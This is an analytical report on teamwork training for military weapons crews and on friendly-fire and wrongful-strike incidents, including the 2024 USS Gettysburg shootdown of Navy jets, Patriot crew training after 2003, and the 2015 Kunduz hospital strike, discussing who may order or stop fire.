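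One lesson shows two responses to the same incident. A supervisor stops receiving aircraft altitudes over a data link, and the tactical action officer wants to know why. In the first version, the supervisor shouts at the colleague who failed to report the fault, and the rest of the team waits for direction. In the second, the supervisor relaxes, asks around, learns that the link's frequency has changed and restores the link, leaving the question of blame for a debriefing. The calmer response also makes the colleague more likely to report the next fault.

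### Learning each other's jobs

Cross-training teaches crew members what their colleagues do, often by having them take turns in each position. An air warfare coordinator who has worked as identification supervisor knows what evidence the supervisor has and how long it takes to check. The coordinator can then ask for the right information, or notice that the supervisor is too busy to provide it.

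In *The Impact of Cross-Training on Team Functioning*, Volpe, Cannon-Bowers and colleagues randomly assigned 80 male undergraduates to receive cross-training or not, and to work under a high or low workload. Cross-training improved teamwork, communication and performance. The researchers had predicted that its benefit would depend on workload, but it did not. In *The impact of cross-training and work-load on team functioning*, however, Salas, Blickensderfer and Bowers (1998) tested 40 three-person teams on a simulated radar task and found that cross-training made a difference only when the workload was high.

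Both experiments found that cross-training can help teams when they are busy, which is when a weapons crew most needs it, but their results differ on whether it helps at quieter times. Shortening the training may weaken its effect. Cooke, Cannon-Bowers and Kiekel (2000), in *Improving Teams' Interpositional Knowledge Through Cross Training*, found that traditional cross-training taught people more about each other's jobs than the alternatives tested. Teams with more of this knowledge also performed better, though this may be because abler teams learned more.

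### How a crew corrects itself

TADMUS also trained leaders to brief their crews before an exercise and debrief them afterwards. The main method is guided team self-correction, also called team dimensional training. The crew reviews four aspects of its own teamwork, with questions such as these:

| Aspect | What the crew might ask itself |
|---|---|
| Information exchange | Did anyone know something that the captain needed and didn't get? |
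| Communication | Were reports clear, complete and short enough to follow? |
| Supporting behaviour | Did we correct mistakes and help whoever was overloaded? |
| Leadership and initiative | Did anyone set priorities or speak up when the crew lost direction? |

In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith describe how students learn the method. After a half-hour workshop, the students run a combat scenario while observers write down good and bad examples of teamwork. An instructor replays the scenario, pausing where crews often go wrong to discuss their decisions, and then guides the crew through the four aspects.

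Before the second scenario, the student playing the captain briefs the crew on the improvements it agreed to make. Afterwards the captain leads the debriefing with little help from the instructor. The crew starts with a blank form and has to recall specific moments when its teamwork was good or poor. Observers then comment on how well the crew ran the debriefing. This gives the crew practice at debriefing itself, which it can continue without an instructor.

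*Guided team self-correction* (2008) compared this method with the Navy's more common debriefing, which went through events in chronological order and involved the crew less. In the first of two studies, with 25 Navy command teams, the new method gave people a more accurate understanding of teamwork. In the second, with 13 teams, it led to better teamwork and results.

This is some of the most relevant evidence for weapons crews, because the participants were Navy teams and the comparison group was also debriefed. The benefit therefore came from the kind of debriefing, not just from having one. But 13 teams is a small sample, and teams that perform better in an exercise may not attack the wrong aircraft less often.

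The method probably suits an Aegis crew better than the two soldiers in a Patriot cabin. In a debriefing, an Aegis crew can discover that one specialist knew something the others needed. Patriot crews could learn the same lesson only if their battalion took part in the training.

### Six crews in Monterey

*The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance* (Green, 1994) analysed one TADMUS experiment in detail. The participants were students at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, most of them military officers. They formed six teams of five, and each team played the tactical action officer and four specialists on an Aegis-type simulator. Each team went through one low-stress and one high-stress scenario before training and again afterwards.

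Two teams received no significant training. Another two learned to recognise stress in their colleagues, take over some of their work and pass on information before anyone asked for it. They also watched videos of good and bad teamwork and practised on the simulator. The last two teams received the same training, but the experimenters also prompted their tactical action officer to summarise the situation every three minutes. The other team members then needed to report only what differed from that summary, which would reduce talking when the crew was busy.

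Two observers rated each team from 1 to 7 on a list of performance measures. The untrained teams' average scores hardly changed, while both trained groups improved in low-stress and high-stress scenarios. The effect of training was statistically significant (p = 0.011), so a difference at least this large would occur about 1% of the time if training had no effect.

That figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The analysis used 24 scores from after the training, but they came from only six teams, each rated by two observers in two scenarios. Scores for the same team are likely to be similar, so they don't count as 24 independent results. Even if both untrained teams had improved less than all four trained ones, chance alone would produce that pattern about 7% of the time (1 in 15).

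The stress level had no significant effect on performance either. The high-stress scenarios may not have been stressful enough, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the training protects crews from stress, which was its main purpose.

It also did not measure wrongful engagements. The scenarios often left a contact's true intentions unresolved, as real encounters do, and the experimenters were more interested in how teams adapted and coordinated than in whether their decisions were right. Johnston and colleagues later had trouble getting raters to agree on scores from the same performance index, so they revised it and retrained the raters.

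The summaries every three minutes could improve a crew's checking because they give a specialist with contrary evidence a regular chance to object. But they also prime everyone with the senior officer's view, which could make the checking worse, unless the officer asks for the specialists' assessments first. Green recommends guarding against biasing the decision-making process.

The programme's final experiment combined training with a new display for the captain and tactical action officer. The full TADMUS courses would have taken about 12½ hours, so the researchers chose about 5½ hours of decision-making and teamwork training. They planned to compare eight six-person teams that had the training and the display with eight that had neither. A later analysis found that the combination improved decisions. But the trained teams also spent an extra day on the experiment, and this kind of comparison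 cannot separate the effect of the training from that of the display.

### Teaching Patriot crews to expect surprises

After the 2003 shootdowns, Army researchers drew on the Navy's work to argue for a different kind of Patriot training. *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) distinguishes routine expertise, which is enough when a situation is what it appears to be, from adaptive expertise, which people need when it isn't.

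When experienced people make quick decisions, they usually recognise a familiar pattern, recall what to do about it and imagine how that would work out. They seldom list their options and score each one. An operator who has practised only on genuine missile tracks may have no pattern for a false one, and so may mistake it for a missile.

Hawley and Mares propose that crews master the basics and then face increasingly unfamiliar and confusing scenarios, with immediate feedback on why each decision was right or wrong. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had similarly called for "unbriefed surprises" in training. Repeating the false tracks of 2003 would not be enough, because crews might learn to look only for those. Trainees start to recognise a scenario after about three uses and play to beat it, so instructors need a steady supply of new ones.

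The researchers also recommended teamwork training based on crew resource management (CRM), since experts do not automatically work well together as a crew. They cite Army research on aircrews in which coordination training was as effective as keeping the same people together. Such training would be especially useful for missile units, where crews often change. Each member still needs technical skill before joining a crew.

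Lack of time was a major obstacle. One Patriot battalion expected new arrivals to pass its basic crew certification within 180 days and its advanced certification within 270. In interviews, soldiers often called the basic certificate a learner's permit. By comparison, an Israeli Patriot officer needed at least 31 months of training and unit experience to become a fully certified tactical control officer, and an American en-route air traffic controller needed 28 to 40 months.

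Hawley and Mares use a rule of thumb that even entry-level expertise in a complex activity takes 5,000 hours of practice, or two years of full-time effort. At that rate, 270 days would provide about 1,850 hours, even if soldiers did nothing but practice. The rule does not come from studies of missile crews, and the longer Israeli course does not prove that Israeli crews make fewer mistakes. Still, the comparison makes it doubtful that nine months in a busy unit can produce experts.

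### What the Army adopted

The Army made some of these changes. Hawley describes a demonstration of new training methods for Patriot units, which he calls a tentative first step. He also describes plans to replace some crew drills with exercises in active thinking.

The 2006 operational test of Patriot's new software could not show whether adaptive training works, because the test unit's instructors repeated many of the old faults, including poor feedback.

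The Army's evaluators concluded that the upgraded system demanded more of operators than the existing training standard prepared them for. Yet the request to release the upgrade to units mostly did not address these problems. According to Hawley, this had happened before. Testers treated soldiers' performance as secondary, and developers dismissed failures as training problems that could be fixed later, but most were never fixed.

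*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) had already identified three obstacles to developing adaptive crews: too little time before soldiers moved to other jobs, poor training methods, and weak motivation to develop as air-defence professionals. A better training scenario might improve the methods but would not keep experienced operators in the job.

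### What Patriot soldiers considered most harmful

More than a decade later, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators. The researchers asked them to rank eight problems by how much each could harm a mission. The average scores below come from 26 of them, and a score of 8 means most harmful:

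| Problem | Average score |
|---|---|
| Not fully understanding how the system works | 6.9 |
| Failing to understand and combine critical information | 5.6 |
| Not understanding one's own role in the tactical situation | 5.1 |
| Fixing on one thing and neglecting the rest | 4.8 |
| Losing track of the system's mode | 4.3 |
| Difficulty identifying tracks | 3.8 |
| Automation bias | 3.0 |
| Doing two crew members' jobs at once | 2.8 |

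Automation bias came second to last, although investigators had blamed overtrust for the 2003 shootdowns. Most soldiers said their training had stressed the consequences of automation bias so heavily that they would not simply go along with the machine. The training may have succeeded in this, but knowing that blind trust is dangerous does not enable an operator to recognise a wrong label. In Skitka's experiment with student pilots, warnings about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

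The interviews suggest that the top and bottom of the ranking are connected. An operator who does not know how a fault or a radar setting affects the display may accept a wrong label without being lazy or complacent. The warrant officers, Patriot's technical specialists, were more worried about automation bias than the other groups, perhaps because they knew more ways the system could go wrong. However, the groups were too small for a meaningful comparison.

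Some soldiers ranked track identification low because several people take part in it. Their confidence is justified only if those people have different evidence and really check it.

The researchers also asked soldiers which single skill would help most. Of the 31 answers, eight were about understanding the system and applying that knowledge, seven were about critical or adaptive thinking, six were about learning and remembering the large amount of technical material, and four were about thinking faster. Only one was about knowing other people's roles. The soldiers mostly wanted to become better individual operators, though many of the problems they described involved the whole crew.

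Drzymala and colleagues proposed seven changes to training:

- Measure supervisory skills directly, as well as whether the crew destroyed the missile or spared the friendly aircraft.
- Teach why the system behaves as it does, including its limits.
- Show operators early on how their crew fits into the wider chain of command.
- Use team discussions away from the consoles to think through the indirect effects of an action.
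- Teach CRM before crews start their air-battle exercises.
- Specify what information the crew needs for situation awareness and where it comes from.
- Cross-train crew members before they deploy.

The first proposal matters because an exercise that scores only the outcome also rewards a crew that fires without checking and happens to be right.

The fifth shows how slowly practice had changed. Twelve years after Hawley and Mares recommended CRM, many crews were still using trial and error to work out how to coordinate. The study identified what soldiers and researchers thought would help, but did not test any of the seven changes.

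### Supervising uncrewed systems

People who supervise drones and other uncrewed systems need many of the same skills as weapons crews, but part of their team is a machine. *Considerations for Adapting Training Technologies for Manned-Unmanned Teaming Operations* (Anania, Atkinson and colleagues, 2020), written at a Navy training centre, identifies communication, trust and workload as three subjects for such training.

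Operators must learn where a machine displays its data, what mode it is in and what it is likely to do next, whereas they can often hear doubt in a human colleague's voice. They also need to practise taking tasks back from the machine or handing them over as their workload changes. The Navy researchers suggest that simulated teammates could help them rehearse this.

Trust is harder to teach because operators can trust a system too much or too little. In 2012 the Defense Science Board recommended training that would "explicitly build trust in autonomous systems". Such training may help operators who ignore a reliable machine, but Patriot crews in 2003 already trusted their system too much. Anania and colleagues instead want operators to learn how a system works and gain experience with it, so that their trust matches what it can do.

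Rebensky, Nguyen and colleagues point out in *There's no "I" in HAT*, a paper with Air Force funding, that trust should also vary by task. An operator might reasonably rely on a drone to avoid obstacles but not to identify an enemy and fire without approval. Software updates can also change the machine's behaviour without the operator knowing what changed, so training would have to continue after each important update. Otherwise, an operator who rightly trusted the old version could trust the new one too much.

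Both papers set out what people should learn, but neither tests a course. Some newer experiments test the technology. In *A Cognitive Efficiency Approach to Assessing Workload-Performance Tradeoffs in Human-Autonomy Teams*, 28 military personnel completed ten simulated combat missions, some with an automated aid that suggested when to switch tasks and helped to divide the work. They balanced performance and mental workload better with the aid. This supports giving operators such an aid, but it doesn't show how to train them to notice when the aid is wrong.

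There is little research on how teams adapt to sudden changes, even outside the armed forces. *Coordination restructuring in team training*, a January 2026 study of emergency medical teams, describes training for such adaptation as "understudied". The best teams switched more often between orderly and disordered coordination. In the disordered periods, they combined standard procedures with monitoring each other and speaking up. Missile crews may need the same combination when a track stops behaving as expected, but a method that works for emergency medical teams may not work for them.

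### Testing for wrongful engagements

Combat engagements are too rare to show whether teamwork training prevents wrongful ones, so a simulator trial would be much more practical. Suppose untrained crews fire at 20% of the friendly aircraft that the computer mislabels as missiles, and trained crews at 10%. Researchers would need about 200 such encounters in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each crew faced ten, each group would need about 20 crews, or somewhat more because a crew tends to repeat its mistakes. The Navy has already run a debriefing study with 25 teams.

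The trial would also have to include real missiles and count the ones that get through, because otherwise a crew could earn a perfect score by never firing.

The hardest part would be keeping the false labels surprising. A crew that sees ten in one afternoon will soon check every track, but a deployed crew may see none for weeks. Drzymala and colleagues note that Patriot operators typically work 12- to 24-hour shifts in the field but rarely monitor for that long in training. Researchers could spread the false labels over many ordinary exercises, but the trial would be slower and more expensive.

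Crews would need a second test several months later, after some members had left, because air-battle skills fade quickly. The battery's next crew would also gain little if the benefit disappeared when one experienced officer changed jobs.

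## Why did no one stop USS Gettysburg from firing in 2024?

The two shots that the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at friendly jets probably need different explanations. The crew apparently believed the first jet was an enemy missile. By the time they fired at the second, 92 seconds later, at least one person elsewhere in the strike group had seen signs of a mistake, but nobody stopped the launch.

In December 2024, the Aegis cruiser Gettysburg was escorting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, where the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen, had been attacking ships for over a year. The Navy released its 152-page investigation a year later, with many of the conclusions blacked out. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little training together, a lack of cohesion across the strike group, and a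 lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser.

### The night of December 21

Truman's jets attacked Houthi targets in Yemen that evening, and the Houthis responded sooner than the Navy expected. A US official quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* said the strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones. Gettysburg's crew seem to have been unsure whether the danger had passed when the aircraft came back to land.

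Most of the times below come from Air Force Times. They are in GMT; local time in the Red Sea was already December 22 when the cruiser fired. The 92-second interval is from WHRO's *Navy finds USS Truman’s stint in Red Sea was marred* (2025).

| Time (GMT) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 5 p.m. | Truman launches its strikes |
| About 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. | The Link 16 data network is down |
| 11:25 p.m. | Gettysburg fires at the first jet; the strike group's lawyer notices friendly symbols on a supposed missile |
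| Soon afterwards | A voice on the radio says "Stop shooting at us" |
| 92 seconds after the first shot | Gettysburg fires at the second jet |
| Later | The crew targets a third jet, until someone aboard yells "abort" |
| Almost 11:30 p.m. | The strike group's battle watch captain has still not ordered a halt |

The first jet, an F/A-18F, had been refuelling other aircraft. Its two crew members saw the missile rise and assumed it was aimed at a drone. Then it turned towards them, and they ejected just before it hit. The second crew saw the explosion, switched on their afterburners and kept their hands near the ejection handle. A second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them and exploded in the water, and all four crew members survived.

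Accounts of why the second missile missed differ but are compatible. *Stress of Houthi Combat Was a Key Factor* (2025) says the ship stopped it shortly before impact, and The Washington Times (2025) also says the missile deactivated. The aircrew only saw its motor burn out before it flew past, but a missile that loses its guidance may fly on and miss. Days after the incident, Fox News reported that the Navy was looking into whether Gettysburg had switched off the guidance. If it did, somebody aboard recognised the mistake within seconds of the second launch.

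### A cruiser outside the plan

Gettysburg was responsible for coordinating the strike group's air defence, but it took no part in planning the strikes. The carrier's air wing prepared an air-defence brief, but the air and missile defence commander had not fully approved it and not every unit received it. According to the investigation, as quoted in The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), members of the cruiser's watch team did not understand when the strikes would happen, how the aircraft would leave and return, or how the group might respond to a threat.

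This removed a check that sailors could have made without equipment. A sailor who knew that two jets were due back around 11:25 would have had a reason to ask whether a new contact was one of them.

Commanders also changed the plan during the night, reassigning some strike jets to defend the ships because of the early Houthi response. Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that the change surprised him and that he called his superiors to voice concern. But when the jets returned, some of their communications went unacknowledged, and observers on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had already landed.

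The two ships had little experience working together. Gettysburg operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. A ten-day exercise before the deployment had shrunk to two days because the Navy was short of refuelling ships on the East Coast. One strike group official told investigators that they "never really got a chance to learn from the integration" and had to hurry through a list of items.

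Press reports disagree about how long the ships had been in the Red Sea. Business Insider says Gettysburg fired seven days after entering it, whereas Air Force Times says Truman arrived ten days before the incident and Gettysburg arrived four days after Truman, on December 18. If Gettysburg's date is right, Truman arrived on December 14, about a week before the shooting, which is also when SOFREP says the strike group entered the region. The "ten days" is therefore probably a mistake, and the seven days probably apply to the carrier, Truman. Gettysburg had been back for only three or four days.

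### Why the jets appeared as unknown

An Aegis crew normally has several ways to recognise a friendly jet. One is Link 16, a network through which ships and aircraft exchange data. Each aircraft on it automatically transmits its identity and position, and Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* points out that the pilot doesn't need to speak. On Gettysburg the network had worked poorly for weeks. It came back more than two hours before the shooting, but the investigation also mentions a problem with these position messages, so the cruiser's screens may still not have shown the jets correctly.

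TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes a list of faults in the identification friend or foe (IFF) system. The display sometimes showed old replies, left out replies in the newest encrypted mode, or failed to match replies with the tracks that the ships shared. Several watchstanders told investigators that such problems were frequent, but those on duty during the shootdown didn't know the system was failing at the time.

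One reason was a change of watch in the combat information center while the jets were returning. The Washington Times reports that the incoming operators did not know about the IFF malfunction. Information about such faults had not travelled properly up the chain of command either.

The chance that a silent contact is a missile depends on whether the IFF system is working. Suppose a ship's radar detects 90 friendly aircraft and ten missiles, and that a working IFF system gets replies from 95% of the friendly aircraft. Only four or five friendly aircraft stay silent, so a silent contact is a missile about 70% of the time. If the system has failed completely, all 100 contacts are silent, and only 10% of them are missiles. An operator who doesn't know about the failure will still think the chance is 70%, and one who also believes that every friendly aircraft has landed will think it's close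 to 100%.

Two other sources of data were weak at the same time. The cruiser had reduced its main radar's coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. Jets that had been out of view may then have looked like new contacts with no history. The E-2D Hawkeye, a radar aircraft, could have supplied an independent picture, but its radar was not working properly.

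The two jets were tagged "unknown" instead of "friendly". An unknown contact isn't necessarily hostile, so the crew made a further mistake in deciding these were cruise missiles. A jet descending towards its carrier can resemble a missile closing on a ship, much as the Tornado resembled an anti-radiation missile to a Patriot computer in 2003. But investigators found "multiple data points" from which the crew should have known the aircraft were friendly. They blamed the sailors' "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working, together with distractions on watch.

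Fatigue may have made those data points easier to miss, since some of the cruiser's watchstanders had been on duty for more than nine hours. These tired watchstanders may have known about the evening's faults, while the fresher people working with them did not.

### The captain's decision

Investigators put most of the blame on Hodges. They called his decision to engage "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) and The Washington Times. TWZ quotes the phrase as "neither responsible nor prudent". The other three are almost certainly right, and the difference hardly affects the verdict.

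The investigators measured the captain's decision against the "totality of information" available to him. This is a demanding standard for someone who thinks a missile is seconds away. A captain may not be aware of all the information available on his ship, and anyone who already knows that a contact was friendly can more easily see which clues mattered. The investigators acknowledged part of this, writing that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him. They also found that he had "low situational awareness" and that his team "was unable to help him regain it".

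Still, the investigators concluded that the captain could have understood and reduced two of the underlying problems, faulty equipment and the watch teams' weak skills. A captain who knows that his identification systems keep failing can insist on an extra radio call before firing at anything that might be an aircraft. A Navy helicopter commander who saw one of the missiles told investigators there had been no warning before the shot. A warning on a shared radio channel might have given the pilots a chance to identify themselves, though the accounts of the investigation don't establish that there was time to give one.

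### After the first missile

The cruiser's bad data explains less about the second shot, because people elsewhere had better information by then. At 11:25 the strike group's lawyer saw "blue tracks", the symbols for friendly forces, on what others had identified as a cruise missile. So at least one display in the group correctly showed the contact as friendly.

The published times suggest that there was at least half a minute after this warning in which to prevent the second launch, if they all come from the same clock. The lawyer noticed the friendly symbols before 11:26. The first launch took place no earlier than 11:25 and the second followed 92 seconds later, so the second came no earlier than 11:26:32.

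Half a minute leaves little time for a message to go from a lawyer to the staff, to the cruiser and then to the person at the controls, but it's long enough to say "hold fire" on a circuit that everyone monitors. The Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", for a possible friendly-fire incident.

The battle watch captain, who ran the strike group staff's watch, was in a position to pass an order to stop the engagement. According to the investigation, for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement, this officer did not cancel it or tell the ship to hold or cease fire. An order within the first minute and a half might have prevented the second launch. Investigators also found that the admiral commanding the strike group should have stepped in to stop the engagement.

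The staff may have hesitated because they weren't sure what was happening. TWZ describes confusion over what Gettysburg was firing at, and the carrier and the cruiser gave the aircrews conflicting information. An officer who suspects that one target is friendly may also fear that a general cease-fire would let a real missile through. An order to stop attacking only that track carries less risk, but the officer has to know which track it is.

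The third jet escaped because somebody aboard Gettysburg yelled "abort", which required no new equipment or order from the carrier. Who shouted and what that person had noticed are not public, although knowing this might help other crews as much as knowing the reasons for the two launches.

### What forceful backup requires

Forceful backup is the Navy's term for a watchstander's duty to speak up and persist when something looks wrong. It resembles the stepwise challenges that airlines teach first officers. A sailor who suspects that the IFF display is out of date might say, "IFF is unreliable. Recommend we hold fire on this track until the air wing confirms." If nobody responds, the sailor has to repeat it more firmly, and anyone who hears it should pass it on. Persistence matters especially in a combat information center, where nobody can follow every headset circuit.

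Investigators found that watchstanders throughout the strike group had "sufficient information" and enough time to stop the shootdown, but did not give the formal backup they had been trained and certified to provide. This finding is broader than the Navy's press summary, which mentions only a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser. Certification did not guarantee that watchstanders would provide backup in combat, at least not in a group that had rarely practised together.

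A strike group can have "sufficient information" without any one person in it having enough. One sailor may have known that IFF was faulty, while the people guiding jets onto the carrier presumably knew that some were still in the air. Neither fact alone would have revealed the mistake. Backup would have meant reporting a fault or an aircraft's position without knowing it was about to matter, which is quite different from telling a captain he is wrong.

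The investigators criticised "ineffective communication and informality" among the warfare commanders and the admiral's staff. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the research organisation RAND, told Task & Purpose that those in charge of the ship, air defence and the strike group were not communicating well enough to prevent confusion.

### Silence, a shared mistake or unheard calls?

A lack of forceful backup could mean that people saw the error and kept quiet, or that they didn't notice it. Breaking Defense's summary of the investigation, that crew members at all levels failed "to spot red flags or voice concerns", covers both. No press account of the investigation quotes a sailor who recognised the jets before the first launch and said nothing. Some sailors may still have recognised them and kept quiet, since rank and fatigue both discourage objections.

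For the first missile, the evidence better supports a shared mistake than silence from sailors who knew the truth. The Gettysburg team believed the jets were cruise missiles, the new watch didn't know about the IFF fault, and observers thought the friendly aircraft had all landed. These are the conditions for a common-mode error, in which a team can't correct its captain, however willing its members are to speak up. The finding that they were "unable to help him regain" awareness also fits a shared mistake better.

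Unheard calls matter more in explaining what happened after the first launch. TWZ reports that calls to cease fire were "ignored or unheard", so the crew may have missed them, heard but doubted them, or thought they concerned another target. The call "Stop shooting at us", for example, didn't name a ship or a track. But poor communication alone can't explain the second shot, because the battle watch captain gave no order for anyone to miss.

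The redactions make it hard to tell these explanations apart. Outsiders would need to know who was listening to which circuit, what each person believed at 11:25 and when each cease-fire call went out. Breaking Defense describes the Gettysburg report as the most heavily redacted of the four that the Navy released that day. The Navy also withheld the names of those responsible and any punishments.

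The answer would affect what other crews should practise. If sailors stayed silent, crews need training in raising objections and captains who welcome them. If the sailors all misunderstood the situation, crews would benefit more from announcing equipment faults at every change of watch and confirming with the carrier which aircraft are still flying. If the sailors missed the calls, the group needs a reserved circuit or a stop word that every console operator can hear.

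### What the Navy changed

Since the incident, the Navy has spent more than $55 million, about the price of the lost jet, on correcting faults in Aegis. A Navy official told reporters that the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue." Fixing it should make friendly jets less likely to appear as unknown.

The Navy's training organisation for surface combat also began 15 initiatives. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who oversaw the investigation, recommended sending the report to dozens of units so they could change their own practices. A new Office of Warfighting Advantage is supposed to make sure lessons from such accidents reach future training. These steps are sensible, but the number of initiatives and the amount of money don't show whether crews now catch more mistakes. A senior official said, "I can’t tell you with full confidence that we’ve addressed every single thing."

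Better software also wouldn't have helped the battle watch captain decide what to do after the first report. Strike groups could test their response to such a report by staging one during an exercise and timing how long every ship takes to stop firing. The ships that will deploy together would need to take part, so the Navy couldn't cut joint exercises to two days.

Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who signed off on the investigation, accepted some responsibility. He wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk from the strike group's faulty equipment and limited proficiency, and that an accurate assessment would have prompted "a questioning attitude and more effective backup". Each fault may have seemed tolerable to the people dealing with it. Someone above the ship needed to notice that a cruiser with unreliable IFF, a poor data link and little practice with its carrier was about to defend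 that carrier at night.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Kuwaiti fire brought down three US F-15Es in March 2026. Early rumours attributed the losses to a ground-based missile system, but the report that TWZ relayed attributed them to a Kuwaiti fighter pilot. The two versions imply different failures of supervision. At a missile battery, as on Gettysburg, several people might have questioned the identification. A fighter pilot may have to identify the target and fire alone, with backup only by radio from a controller or another aircraft. Training a crew to challenge its commander would be of little use to a pilot alone in the cockpit.

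The loss of the first jet did not prevent the loss of the other two. If the shots were almost simultaneous, nobody could have learned of the first mistake in time to prevent the next. If there was a pause between them, the Kuwaiti forces may have had the same problem as Truman's strike group, which had to get word of a mistake to the person firing before the next launch.

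## Who may order fire, and who may stop it?

In most weapons crews, one person has the authority to order fire and the others advise. More people usually have the authority to stop an attack, but they may lack the information, time or radio link to do so. In Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, American airmen fired on a hospital for about half an hour although it was on their own headquarters' list of places not to attack.

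### How commanders divide the permission to fire

Rules of engagement are orders on when and against whom armed forces may use force. They can be stricter than the law of war but not looser. They often reserve some decisions for senior officers, so a planned strike in a city may need a general's approval, while a ship's captain can normally order fire at an incoming missile.

Air-defence commanders also set a general level of permission, called the weapons control status:

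| Status | What a crew may fire at | An unidentified aircraft that doesn't answer IFF |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | Anything it has not identified as friendly | May fire |
| Weapons tight | Only what it has identified as hostile | May not fire |
| Weapons hold | Nothing, unless in self-defence or on a specific order | May not fire |

A commander can therefore trade one kind of mistake for another without changing the weapon or the crew. "Weapons free" endangers a friendly pilot whose transponder is broken, while "weapons tight" may let through an enemy whom nobody identifies.

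Under the standing US rules, a unit's commander always has a separate right to defend it against an attack or a demonstrated intent to attack without asking anyone, because a crew can't wait for headquarters while a missile closes in. But the right depends on the crew's own view of the threat, so a crew that mistakes a friendly aircraft for an attacker can fire without anyone else checking. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fired in self-defence, which is why the Air Force's later ban on firing without its approval covered self-defence too.

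Soldiers on the ground make the same mistake. CNA (2018), a research organisation that works largely for the US Navy, describes a unit in Afghanistan's Kunar province that had come under attack every day for a week. In May 2011 its soldiers saw figures moving rocks on a nearby ridge, one with what looked like a weapon, and the commander approved an attack in self-defence. The figures were girls who had been cutting grass with sickles, and the attack killed one of them and wounded four.

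Orders to stop usually come down the same chain of command as orders to fire. A superior can order a crew to cease fire, which lets missiles already in the air continue, or to hold fire, which does not. The operator can also choose not to shoot. On US Army training ranges, anyone of any rank who sees something unsafe may call a cease-fire. Giving everyone that right is harder in combat, because a mistaken call helps the enemy.

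### One decision-maker, several, or a veto for everyone

Commanders can share out authority in three basic ways, and each works differently depending on whether the target is real:

| Arrangement | If the target is a real threat | If it is friendly or civilian |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides, others advise | Quick, even if a radio link fails | Doubts help only if they reach that person and he or she listens |
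| Several people must agree | Slow, and one absent or mistaken person can block a necessary shot | Anyone with contrary evidence can prevent the attack |
| One person decides, anyone may stop it | Quick unless somebody objects by mistake | Whoever notices the error can act on it, even after the order to fire |

A single decision-maker makes responsibility clear, but information that others hold is useful only if it reaches that person. In February 2010, a Predator drone crew watched three vehicles in Uruzgan province for a US Special Forces team that expected an attack. Analysts at another base told the drone crew that there were children in the group. The analysts had no direct link to the team on the ground, and according to CNA, the team never learned of their report. The team called in helicopters, which fired on the convoy and caused 23 civilian casualties.

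Requiring several people to agree would have helped in Uruzgan if the analysts had been among them, but much less if the extra vote had gone to another officer who relied on the drone crew's summary. Joint approval suits planned strikes, where a delay may mean only a missed opportunity, but a ship's crew facing an incoming missile might lose the ship while waiting for a second person to approve firing.

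If everyone on a team may stop an attack, the team can still act as fast as a single decision-maker, but the more people hold a veto, the more often somebody will use it wrongly. Commanders can limit the harm by deciding what an objection covers and how long it lasts. On a warship, a call to stop could apply to only one track, so that the ship can still defend itself against other missiles, and could lapse if the captain hears the reason and repeats the order. In a planned strike, it could stay in force until somebody answers it.

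People who have the right to stop fire must also use it. The helicopter pilots at Uruzgan stopped firing and reported possible civilian casualties when they saw people in brightly coloured clothes, typical of Afghan women, running from the vehicles. The battle watch captain in Gettysburg's strike group had the power to stop an engagement but gave no order for almost five minutes.

### Kunduz, 2015

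Kunduz and, later, Kabul show what can happen when the people who see the target, those who have other relevant information and those who decide whether to fire are in different places. Neither case is evidence about autonomy, because people chose the targets and aimed the weapons in both.

On October 3, 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a trauma hospital run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, killing 42 people. General John Campbell, the US commander in Afghanistan, summarised the military's own investigation that November. The investigation found that the intended target was a government building about 400 metres away that the Taliban had seized. It also found that the American ground commander, who was with a force supporting Afghan troops, could see neither building.

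The crew had taken off early to help troops in combat, without a full briefing and without the list of protected sites in the aircraft's computer. The aircraft's video link and electronic messaging then failed. The crew thought they were under missile attack, so the pilots moved to a more distant orbit. From there, when the crew used the target's coordinates to aim the sensors, they saw an open field. They searched nearby for a building that matched the description they had heard, and found the hospital.

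Crew members doubted they had the right building. They saw no hostile activity there, and when the aircraft returned to its first orbit, the same coordinates pointed to a different building, which was the real target. When they asked the ground controller for more detail, the controller passed on a description from Afghan forces that also roughly fitted the hospital, and the crew relied on it instead of the coordinates.

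About a minute before firing, the crew gave their headquarters at Bagram the coordinates of the building they were about to attack. Staff there had access to the no-strike list, which included the hospital, but did not notice that the coordinates matched. They also believed the troops on the ground needed immediate protection, so the urgency of self-defence weakened this check too.

The gunship opened fire at 2:08 a.m. MSF got through to an officer at Bagram at about 2:20. Headquarters did not realise what was happening until 2:37, and by then the aircraft had stopped firing. The hospital's staff knew the attack was a mistake, but had no quick way to reach anyone who could stop it.

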